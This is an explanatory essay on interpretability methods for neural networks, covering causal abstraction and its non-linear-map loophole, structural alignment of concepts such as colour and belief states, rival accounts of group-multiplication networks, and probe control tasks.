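These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, are input-injective with probability 1 when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. Output-surjectivity can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, because some words may never be the model's top prediction, whatever the activation, but earlier research found that this rarely happens. None of the conditions concerns how the network computes its answer from the input.

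The proof turns $\phi$ into a lookup table. In a small example, the puzzle has four binary inputs and the algorithm has one intermediate variable, $B_1$, which records whether the first pair matches. The 16 possible inputs can be numbered from 0 to 15 by reading each as a binary number. Because no two inputs share an activation, $\phi$ can replace each activation with the number of its input, written twice. The activation for (1, 1, 0, 1) becomes (13, 13), and the activation for (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (8, 8). Either copy determines $B_1$, because the number identifies the whole input, including whether its first pair matches.

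Swapping the first number between the two runs gives (8, 13), which no input produces. There are 240 such mixed pairs. For each one, the person constructing $\phi$ works out the algorithm's output. For (8, 13) the output is yes, because neither the first pair in input 8 nor the second pair in input 13 matches. She then defines $\phi^{-1}(8, 13)$ to be some activation that never occurs naturally and from which the network outputs yes. Output-surjectivity ensures that there is one. Because a small change in an activation changes the output only slightly, infinitely many nearby activations also give yes, so she never has to use one twice. Once she has done this for all 240 pairs, the network passes every interchange intervention.

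The full proof does this layer by layer for an unlimited number of inputs and uses the free neurons to carry earlier variables forward. In each case $\phi$ performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only produces an answer chosen in advance. A network that preserves all the information in its input has enough distinct states for someone to label however they like. Chalmers's clock with a record of its inputs worked for a similar reason.

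### What happened when researchers trained the maps

Nobody would construct such a table by accident, so the theorem alone doesn't show whether the maps that researchers actually train have this fault. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest left the neurons as they were, the second was linear, and the third was a reversible neural network whose complexity they could adjust.

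Their main task was a larger version of the matching puzzle, in which each of the four items was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units. Linear maps scored well in the early layers but much worse in the third, as in earlier work. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly at every layer, so only the linear results suggest that the network keeps the two comparisons in its early layers. Even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most complex maps reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy, compared with about 50% for a variable with no effect.

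The results were more extreme for language models. The researchers tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, on indirect object identification. For example, if a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and continues "Kristi gave it to", the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four models, and the alignment was perfect for each of them before any training.

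The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, so it doesn't cover these untrained models. A likely explanation for their scores is that the interpreter measures the output after an intervention, when the activation has already passed through the map and back, so the map can supply an answer that the network couldn't have found.

More encouragingly, simpler maps became sufficient as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test at many points during its training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout. One-layer and two-layer maps became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly keeping pace with the model's own performance, which began to improve at around step 3,000. This pattern is what one would expect if training gradually built the variable into the model.

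The maps did fail for one algorithm on the matching puzzle, which stores the first item and does all the comparing in a single step at the end. All three kinds of map stayed at about 50% accuracy. The maps were probably too small, so their failure is weak evidence that the network doesn't work this way. A map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but one trained on 1.28 million could not get above 55% even on its training examples.

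The network still held the information, since no two inputs produced the same activation in ten samples of 1.28 million inputs each. But by the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same answer were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for the closest ones with different answers. A map would have had to tell apart activations that were almost identical. The search for a map can also fail when it should succeed. In one of five training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the model learned the language task but the researchers found no alignment, which they attributed to poor training of the map.

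### Linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, and there is some evidence that it works. Sutter and colleagues trained networks on a task with three pairs of items. Write $p$, $q$ and $r$ for whether the first, second and third pair match. The correct answer is

$$(p \wedge q) \vee (q \wedge r) = q \wedge (p \vee r)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The two sides always agree, but they suggest different algorithms. Following the left side, a network would compute "$p$ and $q$" and "$q$ and $r$" and then combine them. Following the right side, it would compute "$p$ or $r$" and combine that with $q$.

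The researchers trained one network to hold the left-hand variables in its second layer and another to hold the right-hand ones, so they knew which algorithm each network used. Linear maps scored practically 100% for the correct algorithm in both networks. They scored about 75% for the wrong algorithm in the left-hand network and about 65% in the right-hand one. Non-linear maps scored nearly 100% for both algorithms in both networks, so their scores didn't show which algorithm each network used.

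However, this test favored linear maps, because the training method had forced each variable into a fixed group of neurons, where any linear method should be able to find it. Networks that develop their own encoding may store variables differently. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, that learned to repeat sequences. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the vector's order of magnitude. The positions are nested like the layers of an onion, so a rotation can't separate them. An interpreter who allows only linear maps would miss the position variable and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't track position.

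Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly. This is somewhat reassuring, but most methods for finding causal variables assume linearity, so they would be unlikely to find a counterexample. Linear maps can also be misleading. Some that Sutter and colleagues trained scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

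### A limit on complexity

One compromise is to allow non-linear maps but only simple ones. An eight-layer map that works on a random network is too powerful, and one could simplify it until it stopped working there. But simplifying a map also tends to make it less accurate, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

In the task with three pairs, two simple kinds of map led to opposite conclusions about the same networks, which had learned the task in the ordinary way. Linear maps favoured the right-hand algorithm, and their score for the left-hand algorithm fell to about 50% in the later layers. But a non-linear map with one layer of four units was nearly perfect for the left-hand algorithm, while in the second layer non-linear maps of any width fell short of a perfect score for the right-hand one. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that these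 networks may have first encoded the left-hand variables linearly and then moved to a non-linear code.

Researchers who train probes had the same argument years earlier, about how powerful a probe can be before it learns the concept by itself. They proposed several remedies, including control tasks with arbitrary labels, but never agreed on one.

### New inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion that, in a minimal sense, every suitable network implements every algorithm. They see some value in this result, because the proof shows how to control the network using the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every implementation explains something. A good explanation has to predict what the system will do in situations that nobody has tried.

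Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can solve the matching puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child really uses the two-step algorithm, they should also manage when the faces are replaced by arrows pointing up or down. If they fail, their internal representation did not stand for sameness in general. There is some evidence that this kind of test works for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

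This reply works well against the lookup table, which has no entries for inputs that its maker never considered. It is less clear how well it works against trained maps. Geiger and colleagues say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the interventions that the theorem guarantees exist. That fits the results for the algorithm that stores the first item, but not those for the two-step algorithm or the language task, where such maps were very successful. All those scores came from test examples not used in training, so the maps did generalise, even though the networks had learned nothing.

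The outcome depended on how new the test examples were. In the main experiment on the language task, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find any alignment for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, non-linear maps remained perfect and linear maps did reasonably well.

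Of all the restrictions, this one most cleanly separated a model that can do the task from one that can't, and it did so without banning non-linear maps. But the evidence comes from a single task and a single algorithm. The researchers didn't report whether a wrong algorithm would also carry over to new names in a trained model, which is the harder case. The interpreter also has to decide in advance which changes should make no difference. She can easily see that the names don't matter in a sentence about a mango, but she may not know what to vary when she doesn't yet understand the concept.

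### Comparison with an untrained network

An easier safeguard is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and see how much better the trained network does. Without this comparison, a score of 100% for a trained model shows very little. On the language task, it would have immediately revealed that the eight-layer map scored the same on both networks.

A gap between the trained and random networks' scores is harder to interpret. With linear maps, the wrong algorithm scored 65% to 75% on the three-pair task, well above 50%. A random network could easily score lower, which would make the wrong algorithm appear to have some support. The interpreter would then need to compare it with a rival algorithm on the same trained network.

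Training also changes how easily a map can extract the information. The Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters scored lower after training than before it. Although neither model learned the task, Sutter and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because the activations of small models tend to crowd into a few directions late in training, which would make it harder for a map to extract the information it needs. The difference in score between a trained and an untrained network therefore partly reflects the shape of the activations, and not only whether the network uses the variable.

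### Several explanations for one network

Even without an extravagant map, the evidence can fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. An interpreter can isolate a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour (a circuit) and then work out what that part computes, or she can start from an algorithm and look for it inside the network.

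Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could pass them in different subspaces of its activations. Méloux and colleagues found these rivals because they enumerated all the candidates, whereas an ordinary search stops at the first good match and misses the others. It is unclear how far these results carry over to large models. A richer task provides more ways to rule out a wrong explanation, but a larger network also has more places where one might fit. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests, which should at least reduce the number of candidates.

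Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a hiring model rejects applicants for senior jobs if they have a gap in their employment or have worked part-time. The model might combine the job's seniority with each fact separately, or it might first merge the two facts into "gap or part-time" and then check whether the job is senior. An auditor who only wants to know whom the model rejects can use either account, because both predict the same decision for every applicant. But an engineer who has to stop the model from penalising gaps needs to know which account is right. If the model keeps the two facts separate, she can disable the variable for "senior job and gap". If it merges them, disabling the merged variable would also stop the model from penalising part-time work, so she would have to intervene earlier in the network.

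## Must the interpreter know the concept's structure in advance?

The interpreter in the four-room example knew that the rooms form a ring before she looked inside the model. Without that knowledge, she would have had nothing to compare the model's states with. This suggests an argument that structure can never confirm a concept that is new to the interpreter:

1. To check a structure-preserving map, the interpreter needs both of its ends: the relations among the network's internal states and the relations among the concept's values.
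2. She can get the relations among the concept's values (the target structure) only from her own knowledge of the concept or from the features.
3. If she gets them from her own knowledge, the concept was not unknown.
4. If she reads them off the features, the check cannot fail, because she is comparing the features with themselves.

If the argument works, a structural check on an unknown concept is either unnecessary or uninformative. Newman's objection seems to make the problem worse, because an interpreter who can pick any relations can find almost any structure.

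The first premise is hard to dispute, but the others all have weak points. Premise 2 is weak because the structure can come from a measurement or a theory that doesn't depend on the features. Premise 3 is weak because an interpreter can know a concept's structure without knowing which internal state stands for which value. Premise 4 is weak because a structure that she reads off the features can still lead to false predictions about things she hasn't looked at yet.

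### One label instead of four

Suppose the interpreter has a floor plan but doesn't know which of the model's four states stands for which room. There are 24 possible assignments. She takes the model's transitions as fixed, so $s_1$ leads to $s_2$, then $s_3$, $s_4$ and back to $s_1$. The floor plan shows which rooms are neighbours, so successive states must stand for neighbouring rooms. The state $s_1$ can be any of the four rooms, $s_2$ can be either neighbour of that room, and these two choices determine the rest. That leaves 4 × 2 = 8 assignments.

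If she also knows that a command moves the device clockwise, 4 assignments are left. If she can then identify one room, only 1 is left. For example, she may know that the device starts in the kitchen, which makes $s_1$ the kitchen.

She needed one label instead of four, and the light sensor could replace even that one. (If she had the sensor but didn't know the direction of the command, two of the eight would survive: the correct one and its mirror image, in which $s_1$ is the hall and $s_2$ is the kitchen.)

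Premise 3 is therefore false if "unknown" means only that nobody has labelled the states. But the interpreter already knew that the device moves around a ring of rooms, so this reply helps only with concepts that she has but can't locate in the network.

### Matching by distance alone

For a concept with many values, an algorithm can search for the right assignment. In unsupervised alignment, researchers supply only the distances within each of two sets of items, and the algorithm looks for the pairing that best preserves them. One measure of how well it does is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

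$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i,j} \sum_{k,l} w_{ik}\, w_{jl}\, \big(a_{ij} - b_{kl}\big)^2$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in the first set, $b_{kl}$ is the distance between items $k$ and $l$ in the second, and the weight $w_{ik}$ is how strongly the alignment pairs $i$ with $k$. A term counts only if the alignment pairs $i$ with $k$ and $j$ with $l$, and it is large if the two distances differ greatly. The formula doesn't depend on what the items are, so it needs no labels.

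The formula also shows why the method fails on symmetric structures. Suppose again that the model's four clusters sit at the corners of a square. If we rescale both sets of distances so that the largest in each is 1, neighbouring clusters are 0.71 apart and neighbouring rooms are 0.5 apart. With weights that add up to 1, the correct pairing and the seven others that keep neighbours together score 0.021, while the remaining 16 score 0.095. The algorithm can narrow 24 pairings down to eight but can't choose among those. More accurate measurements wouldn't help, because turning or flipping a square leaves all its distances unchanged. A colour wheel with evenly spaced hues would cause the same problem.

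Human colour perception is apparently lopsided enough for the method to work. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used ratings of pairs drawn from 93 colours. The ratings came from 426 people with normal colour vision, who rated how different the two colours in each pair looked, on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers prompted GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to rate the same pairs, giving each colour as a hexadecimal code. They also calculated distances in two standard colour spaces: RGB, which describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, and CIELAB, in which distances are meant to track the differences people perceive.

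| Compared with people's ratings | Rank correlation (uses labels) | Colours paired correctly (without labels) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random pairing would get about 1.1% right. GPT-4 and CIELAB have nearly the same correlations but very different pairing accuracy. Two sets of ratings can correlate well just because both group the greens together and the reds together, but pairing individual colours correctly also requires the finer structure to match.

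A failed alignment is hard to interpret, though. CIELAB is a serious attempt to describe human colour perception, yet the method paired only four of its 93 colours correctly. An interpreter who used this method to look for colour in a network could easily miss a representation as good as CIELAB. Without labels, she also couldn't count the correct pairs and would have to judge the result by the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. In the comparison with GPT-4, Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times, and runs that ended with a smaller distance tended to pair more colours correctly. But the algorithm returns a best pairing even when nearly all of it is wrong, so she would need some way to tell when that had happened.

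The study also provides little evidence about activations, because it used ratings GPT-4 gave when prompted. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal representation of colour might look different.

### Colour words

Premise 2 leaves out structures that other people have already measured. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for the structure of CIELAB in the activations of three language models trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). In an existing data set, 51 speakers of American English had named each of 330 colour chips. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common names and calculated the average CIELAB position of the chips given each name. For comparison, they put each name into the same simple sentences and averaged the model's activations for that name.

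They then tested whether colours that are close together in CIELAB are also close together in activation space. The rank correlations in the best layers were 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. When they shuffled the colours' CIELAB positions, no significant correlation remained. They also trained a linear map to predict each chip's CIELAB position from the activations for its names. They scored the map by the share of variance it explained, minus the share a map explained when the positions were shuffled. The score was 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA.

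So the correspondence is real but rough. The similarities reflected broad groups, such as violet with purple, lavender and pink, but the order within a group didn't consistently agree. Simple statistics on which words occur near each colour word also scored up to 0.72 with the linear map, which suggests that the structure is largely present in the text and doesn't take a neural network to find.

Abdou and colleagues took the structure from an independent source, but they still used labels to make the comparison, since they knew which activations belonged to the word "red". They also studied a concept that nearly everyone has.

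According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), researchers have since reported related findings for other language models. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) extended the comparison to pitch, emotion and taste. The geometry was weak in the early layers, clearest in the middle ones and weaker again later, so someone who examined only the last layer might wrongly conclude that the model lacked it.

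A mismatch with human colour perception isn't necessarily a fault in the model. A model that learns from text might accurately represent how people talk about colours, which could differ from how colours look. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) therefore uses CIELAB as a reference for comparison, without assuming that a text-only model should match human vision.

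### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated the structure they expected before looking for it. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. The transformers received only the symbols. To predict the symbols as well as possible, an observer must track the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called a belief state.

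For example, one process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three hidden states a probability of 1/3. Write $\eta$ for the belief state and $T^{(x)}$ for the table of probabilities that the process, starting from one state, emits $x$ and moves to another. After the observer sees $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

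where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. It was either the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 1, with probability 1/6. So the observer now thinks that a random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and that the fixed 0 comes next with probability 1/3.

Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. An observer who has seen 0 and then 1 knows that the next digit is random. One who has seen 1 and then 0 thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. Both expect a 0 with probability 1/2, but the first observer also knows that the digit after next will be a 0. Discarding this information would make later predictions worse, so Shai and colleagues expected the networks to keep it.

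When a process has three hidden states, every belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process, calculated the correct belief for every input, and fitted a linear regression from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the three probabilities. The regression's outputs, plotted in the triangle, closely resembled the predicted fractal.

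A regression with 64 input variables might produce a fractal from almost any data, so they ran several controls. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs, it still worked on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the network's architecture didn't produce it. And when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its connection to the sequences, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

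A second process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but not those between next-symbol predictions nearly as well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had evidently kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. But Shai and colleagues found the structure only when they joined the activations of all the layers, since no single layer contained it.

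This is a good counterexample to premise 2. The researchers got the fractal from a calculation about the training data, and it's hard to imagine anyone having it in mind as a concept beforehand. They still used labels, because the regression needed the correct belief for every input. The theory also didn't predict that trained networks would represent beliefs linearly. That was an empirical discovery, since somebody had built a transformer by hand that solves the second process perfectly without doing so. Shai and colleagues didn't test how a network updates its beliefs, but a follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), proposed an algorithm that the attention layers could use.

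The method requires a known process, and nobody knows the process behind ordinary text. The original experiments used at most five hidden states and three symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) criticises them as purely synthetic and hides a variable with eight values in natural-looking text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests ordinary language models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on sequences from hidden Markov models given in the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states much better than they recovered random or shuffled ones. For every process except Mess3, the activations also predicted beliefs better than the true next-symbol probabilities did.

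In these experiments the researchers still chose the hidden variable themselves. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to search pretrained models for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents without choosing the variable first. It leaves open whether variables such as grammatical role or type of discourse have this geometry. Theory can at least narrow the search. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves that if beliefs about two interacting agents start independent, they remain so, and a network can therefore store them separately without losing anything. Transformers trained on such interactions did form separable representations.

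### A structure guessed from the features

An interpreter without a measurement or a theory can guess a structure from the features and test it on new evidence. Suppose she has the room-tracking model but knows nothing about rooms. She looks at lists of up to five commands, sees the states repeat after every fourth command, and guesses that the model counts in fours. She can then predict which state the model will reach after 50 commands. If the model learned to handle only short lists, the prediction will probably fail. Premise 4 is true only if she tests the structure on the same evidence that suggested it.

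If the prediction succeeds, she has good evidence for a cycle of four, though she still doesn't know that the cycle consists of rooms.

Mathematics allows an especially independent test. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) reports on models trained to work with standard forms of expressions in an infinite group. The models' solution suggested two results that don't follow immediately from the known algorithm for the task, and the researchers then proved both without the models' help. The proofs show that the results are true of the group but not whether the models rely on them, and researchers can easily mislead themselves about that.

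### Rival accounts of the same networks

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one after another always gives one of the same 120, and together they form a group called $S_5$. Researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements, $x$ and $y$, and output $xy$, the result of doing $y$ and then $x$. The interpreter knows the target structure completely, because she can write down all 14,400 products, but she doesn't know how the network computes them.

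Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix $\rho(x)$ such that

$$\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$$

which is itself a structure-preserving map. On this account, the network converts $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and compares the product with every possible answer $z$ by computing the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $z$ is correct. For example, if the group elements are quarter turns, the trace of a rotation through an angle $\theta$ is $2\cos\theta$. It equals 2 for the right answer, 0 for an answer that is off by a quarter turn and −2 for one that is off by a half turn.

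They had a lot of evidence for this. In one network, two of the representations of $S_5$ explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs, and the researchers could recover the matrices for $xy$ from the hidden layer almost exactly. Removing the more important of these two from the hidden layer raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the part of the outputs that the account didn't predict left the loss unchanged.

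Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and concluded that the networks work by elimination. A neuron might check whether the combined rearrangement sends object 1 to place 3. This happens exactly when the place where $y$ puts object 1 matches the place from which $x$ fills place 3. The neuron can store a number for each place and subtract one number from the other, which gives zero if the places match. If they don't, the neuron can become active and raise the scores of all the answers that send object 1 somewhere else. With enough such neurons, only the correct answer keeps a top score. The rearrangements that send object 1 to place 3 form a coset.

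To support this account, Stander and colleagues intervened on the networks in several ways, and the results were what they expected. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then made the same interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group can't be divided into useful cosets, and the coset account can't be true of those networks. The table gives each network's accuracy:

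| Intervention | $S_5$ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results are nearly the same. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them gave it almost no support, because networks that can't use cosets also pass.

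Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which judges an account of a network by how good a performance it allows one to guarantee. A small network's accuracy can be measured by trying every input, but someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less computation. Their program takes an account and builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. For a given input, the program calculates the margin by which the correct answer wins in the idealised network and an upper limit on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin exceeds that limit, the real network must also be right on that input.

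The coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for all 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The matrix account didn't produce a useful guarantee either, because it doesn't explain how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Yet both accounts correctly described individual neurons. Every neuron dealt with a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and responded the same way to all members of a coset.

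Wu and colleagues found a structure that explains both observations. In one of the two representations that the networks learn most often, the matrices of $S_5$ rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A network uses at least 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of these vectors. Chughtai and colleagues couldn't explain why networks usually learned this representation rather than another with matrices of the same size. The structure explains this too, because the other representation needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 neurons.

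With this account, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and took about a third as long as trying every input. The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because most of the others were close to zero. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the account, for instance by leaving out some of the pairs. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

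A poor guarantee doesn't prove that an account is wrong, because turning an informal description into a proof involves worst-case assumptions. Wu and colleagues admit that theirs may have been too pessimistic about cosets. Unlike the interventions, guarantees are better at supporting an account than at refuting it.

Two accounts can also both be right, but about different networks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) notes that researchers have found two algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza", in networks trained on modular addition. Theory might eventually predict which solution to expect, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically whether training leads networks to learn the group's representations. For now, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, researchers find out which representations a network uses only after training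 it.

All of these researchers could look up the correct product of any two elements. Wu and colleagues' program needs those answers because it guarantees accuracy. An interpreter studying a concept that is new to her would have to guarantee something else, perhaps that her account agrees with the network's outputs. For a large model, she couldn't check the result by trying every input.

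## What does a probe assume, and what does its success show?

Interpreters seldom try to prove anything about a network. Far more often they train a probe and report its accuracy. What that number means depends on whether the interpreter was right about four things:

- She has the concept and can label examples of it. Without the concept she can't train a probe at all. If her labels are wrong in some regular way, the probe learns her mistakes and scores well on them.
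- She divides the concept into values in the same way as the network. If she doesn't, a simple probe may fail even though the network encodes something very close to what she is looking for.
- She has chosen a suitable kind of probe. One that is too simple misses the concept, and one that is too flexible can work out the answer by itself from other information.
- Nothing else in her data goes along with the concept. If every malicious script in her data is also long, a probe that only measures length will appear to detect malice.

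Some of these mistakes make a probe miss a concept that the network has, and others make it detect one that the network lacks, so a low score is no easier to interpret than a high one.

### Did the network do the work, or did the probe?

If an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe itself. The method trains the same kind of probe twice, once on the real labels, such as whether each word in a sentence is a noun or a verb, and once on a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in all contexts. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these random labels, so the probe has to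 memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose the test data consists of "dog", "eat", "run" and "walk", ten times each. "Dog" is always a noun and "eat" is always a verb, while "run" and "walk" are nouns half of the time. The control task assigns each word a label by coin flip, and here "dog" and "eat" are labelled nouns and "run" and "walk" verbs. A probe that only maps each word to one learned label gets 30 of the 40 real labels right and all 40 control labels, so its selectivity is 75 − 100 = −25 points. A probe that uses only a noun-or-verb signal from the activations gets all 40 real labels right. It can't get more than 20 control labels right, because the control task labels half of the real nouns as nouns and half as verbs, and does the same with the real verbs. Its selectivity is therefore 100 − 50 = 50 points.

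Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one could memorise nearly anything, so its extra 0.1 points are weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes words easier to identify.

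Other researchers soon objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique, points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the best way to solve the control task, which makes the task a poor imitation of a linguistic problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. In the example with four words, the memorising probe could succeed only because the activations identified each word.

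Some alternatives change what the interpreter measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of effort or data therefore gets a worse score. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much information the activations add to a baseline, such as the word's identity.

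Control tasks are still in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, and researchers now often design the control around the shortcut that worries them most. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases at the layers the paper focuses on, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance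 and 1 is perfect. Position can't explain these margins, though some other shortcut might.

### From reading to use

A selective probe shows that a concept is there to be read, but the network itself may never read it. One test is to erase the concept and see whether the network gets worse at its task. If the probe reads the concept along a direction $w$, the interpreter can remove that direction from every activation:

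$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

If performance doesn't change, the network probably wasn't using that direction. If performance falls, the network needed either the concept or something else that lay partly along $w$.

The second possibility is a problem because the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction along which the network encodes it. Schouten and Bloem (2025) distinguish the two in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. For example, suppose an activation has two entries, $x = (c + s,\; s)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and $s$ is the strength of something unrelated. Changing the concept moves the activation along (1, 0). But to read $c$ without interference from $s$, a probe has to subtract the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1).

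Editing the activation along the probe's direction also changes $s$. When $c = -1$ and $s = 0$, the activation is (−1, 0). Adding (1, −1) gives (0, −1), which changes $c$ to 1 as intended but also changes $s$ to −1. Erasing the probe's direction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, −0.5). The old probe then outputs zero for both, but the network can still distinguish them.

Editing is usually more informative than erasing, because it predicts a particular new answer and not just a worse one.

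Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, calls a pattern of activations a representation of a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. A probe with good controls tests the first condition, and erasure tests the second. To test the third, a researcher can edit the activations to encode the wrong value of the property and check whether the network makes the corresponding mistake.

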